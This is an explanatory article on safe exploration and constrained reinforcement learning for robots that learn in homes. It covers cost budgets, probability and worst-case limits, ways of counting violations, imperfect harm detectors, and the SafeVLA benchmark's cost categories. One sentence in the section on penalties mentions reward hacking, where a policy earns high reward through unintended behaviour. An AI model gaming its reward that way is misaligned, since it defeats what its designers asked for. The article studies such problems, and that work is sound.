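# Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning for robots that keep learning in homes

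## What does it mean for a robot to learn on the job in a home?

Safe exploration is a branch of robotics and machine learning concerned with robots that learn by trying things. Such a robot must sometimes act when it can't reliably predict the result, and occasionally it breaks a glass or bumps someone's shin. Safe exploration methods let the robot keep trying new behaviour while staying within stated limits, both during learning and afterwards. This is hard in a home because people and their belongings are within reach of the robot's arm, and no engineer is standing by to stop it.

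### Learning by trial and error

The learning method discussed here is reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot arm on a wheeled base has the job of clearing the table after dinner and loading the dishwasher. Many times a second, its computer reads the cameras and joint sensors and sends a command to the motors. The *state* is the whole situation at that moment, including where the plates are, how full each glass is, how fast the arm is moving, and whether a child is standing behind the base. The sensors capture only part of the state, called the *observation*. An *action* is the next command, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left and closing it slightly. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from the observation. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that the designers define. Here it might be 1 whenever a dish comes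 to rest in the rack and 0 otherwise.

Practice comes in *episodes*. One episode starts with a table full of dirty dishes and ends when the table is clear or the time runs out. A *reset* then restores the starting conditions so that the robot can try again. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, and the return of an episode is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates the return that will follow a given action, and they shift the policy towards the actions that score well. The critic learns from experience, so its estimates are worst for actions that the robot has seldom taken.

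A robot that learns by trial and error has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose it picks up wine glasses by the rim and gets 80% of them safely into the rack. Picking them up by the stem would work 95% of the time, but the robot has never tried it, and won't if its policy is always to repeat the best action so far. Unless somebody shows it the better grip, the robot has to try some stems, and the first few may snap. Exploration is often cruder than this. A program adds random noise to the robot's commands, and the learning algorithm reinforces whichever deviations earned more reward. The robot would learn nothing from an action whose result was certain, so engineers can confine the uncertainty or move it somewhere harmless, but they cannot remove it without giving up trial-and-error learning.

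Penalties in the reward are also a poor way to prevent damage. Designers can subtract ten points for a broken glass, but a robot with no prior knowledge has to break a glass to learn about the penalty, and it can make up the points by clearing enough plates. A common remedy is to record harm as a separate number, called the cost, and set a limit on it. Researchers call this model a constrained Markov decision process.

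### Simulation, recorded data and the home itself

A robot's policy can learn in a simulator, from recordings, or on the job, and the risk to a household differs greatly between them.

A simulator replaces the kitchen with a physics program, so the dish robot can break glasses without hurting anyone. The California company Figure trained the whole-body controller of one of its humanoid systems entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, also runs reinforcement learning in simulation (1X, 2026). But a simulator and the physical world respond differently to the same actions, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. For example, the physics program may not accurately model how wet porcelain slides.

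Offline training fits a policy to existing data, such as video of people doing chores or recordings of a robot under remote control. The robot does not move while the network trains, so it cannot break anything. Figure has built its recent work on this approach. Its *Introducing Index* describes a collection of human-behaviour video to which contributors have uploaded more than 16 million clips. Леви's Kommersant article, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, explains that they film with a phone app and body-worn cameras. According to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, new data alone, without a new algorithm, enabled a robot to do the chore in the running example, loading stacked plates in order and recovering from bad grasps and collisions. But a policy trained offline may behave badly in a kitchen unlike any in the recordings.

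Online adaptation means changing the policy after deployment with data that the robot gathers in its own surroundings. This can happen without trial and error. For example, if a technician steers the robot through an unfamiliar chore by remote control and the company adds the recording to the training data, the policy changes because of what happened in that home, but the robot hasn't explored. Companies tend to say that the robot "learns" in both cases, but only trial and error exposes the household to the consequences of the robot's experiments.

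The three also combine. A typical system today gets its general skills from recordings or simulation and leaves online adaptation to correct what remains.

### Why a home invites adaptation

A robot usually still has something to learn when it enters a new home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which presents a model for household robots, points out that every home has different objects in different places. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds towels of different sizes and materials, beds of different heights, and changes in lighting and flooring. Households also have different habits, such as rinsing plates or leaving cutlery standing in the glasses, and they change over time. A toddler who could not reach the table in spring can reach it by autumn.

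Small differences between a robot's training data and its actual task can greatly reduce its performance. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, had a two-armed robot sort LEGO bricks that were smaller than those in its training recordings. The robot approached the bricks well enough, but it often didn't close its gripper far enough to hold them, and it sorted only 54% of them before the deadline. A home robot could have the same problem with a family's espresso cups if they are smaller than any cups in its training data.

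The robot's body also changes. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives, which move its joints, for two million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, so the same command will not produce quite the same motion throughout the robot's life. 1X's specification list, *NEO*, gives continuous AI-based adaptation as the calibration method. That suggests the robot makes some adjustments on the job, but to account for its body rather than to change how it does chores.

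Another way to handle this variety is to train the robot beforehand on so much data that a new home is similar to what it has already seen. How much online adaptation is still needed depends on how well this works.

### Home robots in late 2026

The most informative test so far comes from "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization", which Figure published on 17 September 2026 about its latest robot-control network. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026), and sent a humanoid robot into them to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) under blind evaluation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

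The policy did not learn in those homes. Figure had collected the training data for each chore elsewhere and used one fixed version of the network per task in all 30 homes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the other rules. Figure fixed the scoring before the trials began and gave no credit for partial completion. In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each. Requiring the whole task lowers the score sharply, since a robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a room of fourteen toys only about 56% of the time. Any human intervention for safety also counted as a failure, so the 183 failures can include both runs that a person stopped to prevent harm and runs in which a towel corner ended up two inches out of place. The headline percentage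 does not separate them.

These are company figures that, Gulf News notes, have not been independently peer reviewed, but they include a useful comparison. Figure trained a second policy with the same architecture and chore data but without the human-behaviour video, and that policy succeeded in 9% of trials (Леви gives 8.3%). Offline data therefore supplied much of what the robot might otherwise have had to learn in each home. Figure's previous system, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would operate. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched that system's single-site success rate in homes it had never entered, with half the adaptation data.

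This result could mean that online adaptation will soon be unnecessary, but that depends on why 44% of the trials failed. The robot may have had gaps in its training that more recordings would fill, or it may have needed facts about a particular home that it could learn only by spending time there. The trials can't show which explanation is right, because the robot never adapted to any home. In either case, a 56% success rate is too low for a robot that works unattended.

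1X uses human help to deal with the remaining failures. It promises early owners of NEO "basic autonomy". For a complex chore that NEO cannot yet do, a 1X employee, called an Expert, can supervise the robot remotely at a scheduled time to finish the job and help it learn. 1X has not specified which functions will work without such help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. In April, the company said that robots from its new factory were going to its laboratory and to internal home testing, and that it planned to ship the first robots to customers in 2026. It was still taking pre-orders around the start of October, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

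In January, 1X (2026) also made the bolder claim that a new "world model" lets NEO collect its own data and master new capabilities autonomously. A video model depicts the robot carrying out a request, and a second model converts the depicted motion into motor commands. If NEO did this in customers' kitchens and trained on its own successes and failures, it would be online adaptation by trial and error. But the announcement describes no reward and no practice in a customer's home, and it reports no failures.

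No source found as of early October 2026 documents a home product that learns by trial and error in customers' homes, though a company could be doing this without disclosing it.

### Reinforcement learning on real robots

Reinforcement learning on physical robots happens mostly in laboratories. PARTS, the method from Su and colleagues' work with the LEGO bricks, is a good recent example, and it shows how much the learning depends on what is already in place. It starts from a policy that can already do most of a long task and trains only the subtasks where the policy keeps failing. As with the toys, the probabilities multiply. If the policy completes subtask i with probability pᵢ, it completes the whole task with a probability of roughly p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, so one weak step lowers the success rate of the whole task. A robot rewarded only for finishing the whole task also has very little to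 learn from when it almost never finishes.

First, people watch the robot fail and pick out the weak subtasks. For each one they write down when it begins, which motions the learning may alter and by how much, and what counts as success. AI coding agents turn these notes into ordinary programs that switch the learning on and off, judge each attempt and arrange the next one. The original policy stays frozen. A small extra network, the residual policy, adds a correction to its commands:

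a = C(ā + B · M · u)

Here ā is the command from the frozen policy and u is the correction, between −1 and 1 for each motion. M blocks the motions that the correction may not change, B sets the correction's maximum size, and C keeps the total within the robot's command limits. For the bricks, M let the correction change only the gripper opening. The robot explores by adding random noise to u, so it varies how far it closes its fingers while the rest of the arm follows the frozen policy. Su and colleagues chose this design to focus practice and preserve skills that already worked, but it also limits what the robot can try.

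After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks sorted rose from 54% to 82%. In a second task, a single arm had to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. It succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts before practice and 19 of 20 after 29 minutes of practice, while the best competing method reached 14 of 20. Even with so few attempts, the improvement over the starting policy is convincing, but the lead over the competing method is much less convincing. The abstract also gives a rise from 32% to 61% for the two-armed robot, but this appears to average a success rate on one task with the share of bricks sorted on another, so the separate results are more informative.

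Another competing method, EXPO-FT, keeps updating the large underlying network as it learns. After the same amount of practice, it succeeded in only 4 of 20 attempts, fewer than before it started. The robot sometimes could no longer unplug the cable, which it had done reliably at the outset. Su and colleagues ran EXPO-FT without the human interventions its developers normally use, so the test was harder than usual. A dish-clearing robot that practised on wine glasses could similarly become worse at handling plates.

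The robots practised at fixed stations with people close by. When they were seating earbuds in a charging case, the gripper hid the slot and a seated earbud looked much like one resting on top, so a person checked the automatic success judgements used as rewards. A person also pulled seated earbuds back out of the case and picked up those that fell on the floor. A household would have to do this work itself or go without it, and resetting the task would not repair a broken glass. Su and colleagues report success rates and completion times, but not how often the robots dropped, struck or damaged something while practising.

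## How is a safety limit written for a learning robot?

To judge whether a robot practised safely, someone must first decide what counts as harm, how much of it is acceptable, and over what period. Researchers usually express these decisions as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) sets out the theory for a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one aim and keeps the others within fixed limits. For a robot, the controller maximises the task reward while keeping harm within a limit.

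### The constrained Markov decision process

A CMDP keeps the states s, actions a, reward r(s, a) and discount factor γ of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. To these a CMDP adds:

- the cost c(s, a), which is zero for harmless steps and positive for harmful ones;
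- the budget d, the largest expected cost that the constraint allows.

The expected return J_r(π) of a policy π is its average return over everything left to chance, including where the robot starts and how the world responds. Its expected cost is the same kind of average, written E, with costs in place of rewards:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The task is to find the policy that maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. Designers can give each type of harm, such as striking people or breaking crockery, its own cost and budget.

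A policy that meets the constraint is *feasible*. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest return, so a robot gains nothing by causing less harm than the budget allows.

According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), expected-cost limits are popular partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward. A program that trains a critic to predict future reward can train a second critic to predict future cost in the same way.

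### Why harm is not just a negative reward

With a penalty instead of a constraint, the robot maximises r − λc, where λ is the fixed penalty for each unit of harm. Suppose that in an average session, the dish-clearing robot clears 12 dishes and causes 0.05 hard collisions if it carries plates fast, or clears 10 dishes and causes 0.01 collisions if it carries them carefully. It can also stand still. With one point per dish, the three scores are 12 − 0.05λ, 10 − 0.01λ and 0. Fast carrying scores highest if λ is below 50, careful carrying if λ is between 50 and 1,000, and standing still if λ is above 1,000.

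Choosing the right λ requires knowing the collision rates, which nobody knows before the robot has learned. The right penalty also depends on the reward. If the designers later double the points for each dish, the crossover moves from 50 to 100, and a penalty of 60 now produces fast carrying instead of careful carrying. A budget of 0.02 collisions per session rules out carrying fast in every session, however many points a dish earns, but it still allows fast carrying in some sessions. A robot that carries fast in one session out of four averages exactly 0.02 collisions and clears slightly more dishes than one that is always careful, so its policy is the better solution to the CMDP.

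Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to write safety requirements, partly because of this problem. They also objected that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the robot within a limit while it is learning, even if the penalty eventually produces the right policy.

Penalties can work when somebody has time to tune them. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. With the right penalty weight, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was about as safe as their constrained method and performed about as well. But the right weight varied a great deal between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties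 for a simulated drone that kept straying too close to obstacles, training became unstable. Tuning the weight is riskier on a robot learning in a kitchen than in simulation, because each trial of a new weight could mean more collisions.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping cost separate from reward also helps to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers never wanted. This only works for harms that the cost records. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained learning just moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost, and they answer in part that a cost is easier to reuse. A dish robot that starts doing laundry needs a new reward, but the cost for hitting somebody can stay the same. That seems right for injuries but less so for property, since the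 robot can safely squeeze a towel much harder than a wine glass.

### One collision a day within the budget

Suppose a robot makes 50 trips a day fetching things from room to room. Its designers treat each trip as an episode, assign an undiscounted cost of 1 to every hard collision, and limit the average cost to 0.02 per trip. Since 50 × 0.02 = 1, the robot can meet this constraint and still collide hard with an object or a person once a day on average. To allow only one such collision a year, the designers would need a limit of 1/18,250, or about 0.000055, per trip.

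The average also doesn't show who gets hit. If a toddler is in the way on one trip in ten, and the robot hits the toddler on a fifth of those trips but never collides otherwise, its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The policy is feasible even though every collision is with the toddler. A separate cost and budget for collisions with children would reveal this. The average doesn't show when collisions happen either. At fifty trips a day, a robot that collides on every trip on one day in fifty has the same expected cost as one that collides once a day. And because the budget applies per trip, a family that sends the robot on twice as many errands can expect twice as many collisions from the same feasible policy.

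### Four kinds of limit

Researchers have written safety limits in several other ways. To compare them, let the cost be 1 at every step when the robot presses hard against a person and 0 otherwise, and let C be the total over a trip, without discounting. The main options are:

- **Expected cost:** E[C] ≤ d.
- **Probability of failure:** P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ, so at most a fraction δ of trips contain any unsafe step.
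- **A limit at every step:** the cost never exceeds a threshold τ at any step of any trip. With τ = 0, the robot never presses hard against anybody.
- **Worst outcomes:** CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of trips.

Two hypothetical robots show how much the choice matters. Robot A presses against a person for a single step on one trip in 100. Robot B does so on only one trip in 1,000, but it pins the person's arm against a door for 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 commands a second.

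| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps per trip | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Trips with any unsafe step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average unsafe steps in the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Free of unsafe steps at all times | no | no |

A 0.5% limit on the probability of failure accepts B and rejects A. A budget of 0.05 expected unsafe steps does the opposite.

A limit on expected cost also limits the probability of failure. C is at least 1 on any trip with an unsafe step, so P(C ≥ 1) can't be larger than E[C]. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. Wachi and colleagues call the expected-cost limit a conservative approximation because it also excludes some policies that the probability limit would allow. As robot B shows, a probability limit doesn't guarantee a low expected cost, because it restricts how often failures happen but not how long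 they last.

A CVaR limit implies an expected-cost limit with the same budget, since the average over the worst trips can't be lower than the average over all trips. When costs are never negative, CVaR_α(C) is at most E[C]/α, so designers can also guarantee a CVaR limit through expected cost alone, but they need a smaller budget. For a limit on the worst 1% of trips, the budget must be 100 times smaller.

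A limit on the cost of every step is the strictest kind. If no step has a cost above τ, the total cost of a trip of H steps is at most Hτ, and so are the expected cost and the CVaR. With τ = 0, the probability of failure is also zero. The other limits guarantee zero cost at every step only if their own allowance is zero. The wording needs care because Wachi and colleagues also describe a formulation that bounds only the *average* cost at each step, which still permits an occasional unsafe step.

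Designers can also limit the total cost of every trip instead of the average trip. *Saute RL* (2022) studies this limit and describes it as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. Wachi and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a limit at every step with a moving threshold. The robot starts each trip with budget d, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and must never incur a cost greater than what remains.

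Discounting weakens the link between expected cost and the probability of failure. At 50 commands a second, a collision ten seconds into a trip happens around step 500. With γ = 0.99 it counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than a hundredth of a collision. Mestres and colleagues calculated how much protection this loses. Suppose an episode has T + 1 steps and the designers scale the budget down to match the average discount. The constraint then guarantees a failure probability of at most κδ instead of δ, where

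κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ) / (T + 1)

For a 500-step episode, the length Mestres and colleagues used for their humanoid, κ is about 1.3 when the discount factor γ is 0.999 and about 30 when γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.99, a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only that the failure rate is at most about 30%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the constraint doesn't ensure it.

Mestres and colleagues extended their theory to cover a limit on the probability of failure, but found that using this limit directly tended to stall learning. They suspect that one yes-or-no signal per episode is too sparse to learn from. In their experiments they went back to limiting an expected cost, which they designed so that meeting its limit would also imply meeting the probability limit, apart from the loss due to discounting.

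### Counting violations

"Violations" may mean different things in different papers. The word can refer to *unsafe steps*, the steps at which the cost exceeds the threshold, but some researchers instead count how many times the robot enters an unsafe state. For example, Robot B's accident counts as 100 unsafe steps but only one entry.

Mestres and colleagues measure *unsafe episodes*, the share of episodes with at least one violation. This share depends heavily on episode length. If the fetching robot has a 2% chance of colliding on each trip and each trip is an episode, 2% of episodes are unsafe. If an episode is instead a day of 50 trips and collisions are independent, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of episodes are unsafe.

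Researchers can also count *unsafe policies deployed*, meaning policies with J_c(π) > d that the robot actually used. This measures risk rather than accidents, since a policy can exceed the limit for a week without hitting anyone, or meet it and still hit somebody on its first trip. Nobody can observe J_c directly, so researchers have to estimate it. Wendl and colleagues normally average over 128 runs of a policy, which is easy in simulation. The fetching robot would need two and a half days for 128 trips, and even then a household could hardly distinguish a policy exactly at the budget, which would average 2.6 collisions, from one 50% above it, which would average 3.8.

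The *cumulative excess* measures how far the robot goes over budget as well as how often. Suppose the robot uses four policies in turn, for 100 trips each, with expected costs per trip of 0.05, 0.03, 0 and 0 against a budget of 0.02. The first two exceed the budget by 0.03 and 0.01, for a total excess of four collisions over 200 trips. The last two are under budget and add zero. If they counted as negative excess instead, the sum would be 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. A report could then show no net violation, even though the household should expect eight collisions, all in the first half of the learning.

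Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It includes everything the robot did while learning, not only its behaviour in separate tests. But because it is an average, a long harmless period at the end can bring the rate down after a dangerous start, so it is also useful to know the cost during the worst stretch.

### Why safe steps must not cancel unsafe ones

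The same cancellation can happen within a single episode. Suppose the cost is contact force on a scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.2. Over ten steps, the robot brushes against someone nine times at 0.1 each and strikes them once at 0.9. The total is 1.8, which is under the limit of 10 × 0.2 = 2, even though the strike was four and a half times the threshold.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, avoid this by adding up only the excesses. Their measure over K episodes of H steps is

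C(K) = Σₖ Σₕ max(c(sₕᵏ) − τ, 0)

where sₕᵏ is the state at step h of episode k. A step below the threshold contributes zero, never a negative number, so the ten steps above score 0.7, and no amount of gentle contact afterwards can reduce that. I think most households would agree with this way of counting, since a gentle afternoon doesn't undo a broken wrist.

A limit that applies at every step also requires the robot to look ahead. Once a full tray is sliding off the gripper, for example, no command will keep it off the floor. Xiong and colleagues call a state *potentially unsafe* if every available action carries some chance of leading to an unsafe state, now or later. To find these states, they work backwards from the unsafe states, adding every state where no action is certain to avoid the states already listed, and repeat this for each earlier step. The robot must stay out of every state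 on the resulting list.

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm starts without that list and treats every action as safe until experience shows otherwise, so some violations are unavoidable. They prove that, in a world with S states, the cumulative excess after T steps grows roughly in proportion to √(ST), and that no algorithm can do better in general. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles the cumulative excess, while the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the cumulative excess almost stops growing.

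The proof assumes a finite list of states that the robot can revisit and count, which a kitchen seen through cameras doesn't provide. The growth rates therefore don't apply to a home, but the reason for the early violations still does, so a robot needs prior knowledge to stay within a safety limit from its first step.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A robot that breaks forty glasses while learning never to break one ends up with a perfectly safe policy. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates *safe execution*, in which the final policy meets the limit, from *safe learning*, in which every policy used along the way meets it too. If the robot uses policies π₁ to π_N in turn, safe execution requires only J_c(π_N) ≤ d. Safe learning requires

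J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every n = 1, …, N

A robot that learns by trial and error in a home must be safe while it learns, whereas a policy that learns entirely in simulation or from recordings only needs to be safe when it runs on the robot.

Most methods for expected-cost limits don't guarantee safety during training. Among the well-known algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' 2024 survey that learn online under such a limit, only DOPE has this guarantee, and many of the others have no formal safety guarantee. Seven of the eight methods listed for a fixed limit at every step guarantee safety during training. These guarantees rest on assumptions, often including some prior knowledge of what is safe, so they don't mean that the stricter limit is simply easier to meet.

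Wendl and colleagues require safe learning and report the largest cost recorded at any point in training, so one dangerous policy is enough to make the result bad. But they limit only the expected cost. With the fetching robot's budget, safe learning would still permit one collision a day on average, starting from the first day.

Guarantees of safe learning usually hold only with high probability, and that probability can depend on how long the robot keeps learning. In Mestres and colleagues' theorem, the policy stays within a small margin of the limit through K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the chance of error allowed for each update. If δ̄ is 0.001 and the robot updates its policy every night, the guaranteed probability falls to about 64% after a year and to zero after 1,000 nights. Designers can choose a smaller δ̄, which requires more practice runs before each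 update, though the number of runs grows only slowly as δ̄ shrinks. But they have to decide in advance how many updates the guarantee should cover. Mestres and colleagues' experiments also used fewer runs than the theorem requires.

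## Which household harms can a robot detect and count?

A constrained Markov decision process takes the cost c(s, a) as given. That's reasonable in a simulator, because the program that moves the objects also tracks which ones fall. In a kitchen, a sensor or a trained model has to detect the harm and assign it a number. The learning algorithm then applies the budget to that number, whether or not it matches the actual harm.

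### From a hard push to a frightened cat

Contact force is the easiest harm to measure. Many robot arms can estimate it within milliseconds from the torque in their joints, soon enough to link the contact to the command that caused it. But torque alone doesn't distinguish a person from a stuck drawer, so the robot also needs a camera or touch-sensitive skin to identify what it hit. A robot whose detector treats every hard push as a push against a person learns to leave stiff drawers shut, and training does nothing to prevent bumps the detector misses, such as those behind the robot. High forces are common enough to matter. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. On one suite of tasks, four such models exceeded 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase, at rates of 15% to 23%.

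A microphone could register a breaking glass within a second. Dropped cutlery also clatters, and if the detection model mistakes it for breaking glass, the robot will learn to handle cutlery more cautiously than it needs to. If the model misses a real breakage, a rough grip that gets glasses into the rack quickly will be treated as a good one. Some damage is also discovered late. If someone finds a crack two days after it formed, the robot may have handled the glass several times in between, and nobody can tell which grip caused it.

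Clear water on a pale floor is hard for a camera to see, so designers may count something easier to detect than spills, such as tilt. *SafeVLA-Bench* records when a held object tilts by more than 15 degrees, which happened at rates of 3.5% to 9% on its suite of long tasks. The robot can measure tilt immediately, but counting every such tilt as a harm makes it carry empty cups as carefully as full ones. A tilt count also misses coffee that spills when the robot brakes suddenly with the cup upright.

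A blocked exit stays blocked until someone clears it. The robot's map could show whether a clear path still leads from each room to the front door, but only after the robot next passes through the hallway. The map also doesn't show who left a laundry basket there. If the robot is penalized for baskets the family left, it may learn to avoid the hallway, where it would detect them. But if the baskets it left itself aren't counted, the penalty won't discourage it from leaving more.

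No sensor measures a cat's fear. A model could detect flattened ears or a sudden dash from the room, but cats also run when the doorbell rings, and a robot penalized for every dash learns to avoid cats that were never afraid of it. The clearest sign of fear is that the cat stops coming into the kitchen, but this may take weeks to appear, and until then the robot goes on frightening the cat without penalty. Designers would probably do better to limit something measurable, such as the speed of the arm near an animal.

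A hot pan left near a child may never burn anyone, so the cost signal has to record the danger itself. The robot can measure the pan's temperature with a thermal camera and look for a child with a vision model, but the child may walk in ten minutes after the robot puts the pan down. By then, discounting would have reduced the cost assigned to that action to almost nothing, so the robot has to predict the danger when it sets the pan down. If it misses the danger, it will keep leaving hot pans in unsafe places, but if it mistakes a doll for a child, it could learn not to put pans down at all.

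Whether a pan is dangerous depends on context. In *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, an object's safety depends on the instruction, the object's role and the scene. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13 hazard categories, including getting too close to heat, and sets explicit limits such as a minimum distance from fragile objects. Its designers built the scenes, so they know which pan is hot.

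### What a missed event does to the budget

Suppose the fetching robot collides hard on 2% of its trips, exactly its budget of 0.02, but its detector misses 30% of the collisions. The measured rate is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. The robot appears to be under budget, so the algorithm can let it move faster until the measured rate reaches 0.02. The true rate is then 0.02 / 0.7, or about 0.029. At 50 trips a day, the household has ten hard collisions a week instead of seven.

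False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured rate. If the detector also gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless trips, a true rate of 0.02 is measured as 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 0.024, and the robot becomes more cautious than the household asked it to be. If false alarms occur on more than 2% of trips, even a robot that never hits anything appears to exceed its budget.

False alarms hinder learning more when each one stops the robot, because it then learns nothing from the rest of the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) therefore measures false alarms over a whole episode instead of a single step. One false alarm per thousand steps would cut short 39% of 500-step episodes.

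Designers who know the miss rate can correct for it by lowering the budget to 0.014. To measure the miss rate, somebody has to check the detector's records against what happened. At the true rate of 0.02 collisions per trip, a month of 1,500 trips contains about 30 collisions. If a reviewer watched every trip and found that the detector had missed nine of the 30 collisions, the true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

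The correction also assumes that the misses are random. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* studies learning from a penalty of −1 whenever a supervisor steps in, and shows that random misses only weaken the average penalty, to −0.7 if 30% are missed. Its method, RIFT, performed well despite such misses. It did worse with harms that the supervisor never penalised. When the supervisor stepped in only for horizontal errors, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground.

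A home robot's detector is likely to have blind spots too. Suppose half the collisions happen in front of the robot, where the detector misses 10%, and half behind it, where it misses 50%. Overall it misses 30%, so a true rate of 0.02 is measured as 0.014, as before. Training will mostly remove the collisions in front, because they are detected and penalized more often. Once only collisions behind the robot remain, a measured rate of 0.014 means a true rate of 0.028. So a miss rate measured before training can be badly wrong afterwards, even if the detector hasn't changed.

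### SafeVLA's five costs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, wrote a set of costs for household tasks and applied constrained learning to a vision-language-action model in simulation. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in houses drawn from a set of 150,000 generated scenes. Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a model trained by imitation, and continued with 15 to 25 million steps of reinforcement learning. Throughout, a Lagrange multiplier raised the weight on cost whenever the cost exceeded its budget. Each violation in one of five categories adds 1 to the cost:

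- **Corner:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spot:** it hits an object that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- **Fragile collection:** it disturbs other items in a cluster while handling one of them.
- **Critical point:** it upsets a precariously placed object, such as a knife on a table edge.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something on a list of hazardous objects, such as a gas canister.

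None of these involves a person or a pet. The first version of *SafeVLA* had only two costs, one for moving objects and one for collisions that could damage the robot. It noted that robots can also distress people nearby, but neither cost recorded such distress.

The simulator computes all five costs from its internal records. For example, it finds critical points by giving every object a tiny push, checking which ones move, and then putting everything back as it was. A real robot can't run this test on the knives in a kitchen.

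Zhang and colleagues set the limit on violations at 20% of the level where FLaRe, a method trained only for task success, settled. For finding objects, FLaRe settled at about 11.6 violations per run, so the limit was about 2.3. They chose a relative limit to avoid an arbitrary absolute one, but it is based on a robot that wasn't trained to avoid violations and has no connection to how much damage a household would accept.

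| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and the success rate rose by about three percentage points on average. That is a large improvement, but a robot that commits eight violations every time it fetches something isn't ready for a home. When the robot trained in simple one-room scenes without hazards, instead of in houses with them, its cost when finding objects was 5.0 per run rather than 1.9.

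The breakdown by category is less reassuring, because contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 per run with FLaRe to 0.065, even as corner violations fell from 7.79 to 0.54. Zhang and colleagues report reductions in every category, but that is true only in comparison with SPOC, not FLaRe. If the breakdown covers the usual 200 test runs, dangerous contacts rose from about 4 to 13, and a few bad runs could account for the increase. Still, touching a gas canister counts the same as bumping a wall, so the total would not discourage trading corner violations for dangerous contacts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a simplification.

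*SafeVLA* also used GPT-4 to propose new categories from logs of unsafe behaviour, and the original five costs caught at least 95% of the violations in each new category. But the logs record only collisions and the objects affected, so this check could not reveal harms that involve no collision, such as frightening a cat. A trial on physical robot arms produced demonstration videos but no count of violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adopts two of the benchmark's task families and SafeVLA's network design for comparison.

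### Learning the cost from people

A robot in a home doesn't have a simulator's records of harm, but it could learn what counts as harm from the people around it. One approach is to infer constraints from demonstrations. For example, if nobody ever carries a full pot over the toddler's chair, the robot infers that doing so may be forbidden. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that such methods assume an expert who acts optimally within the unknown constraints. If a parent walks the long way round the table out of habit, the robot would wrongly infer that the shorter route is forbidden.

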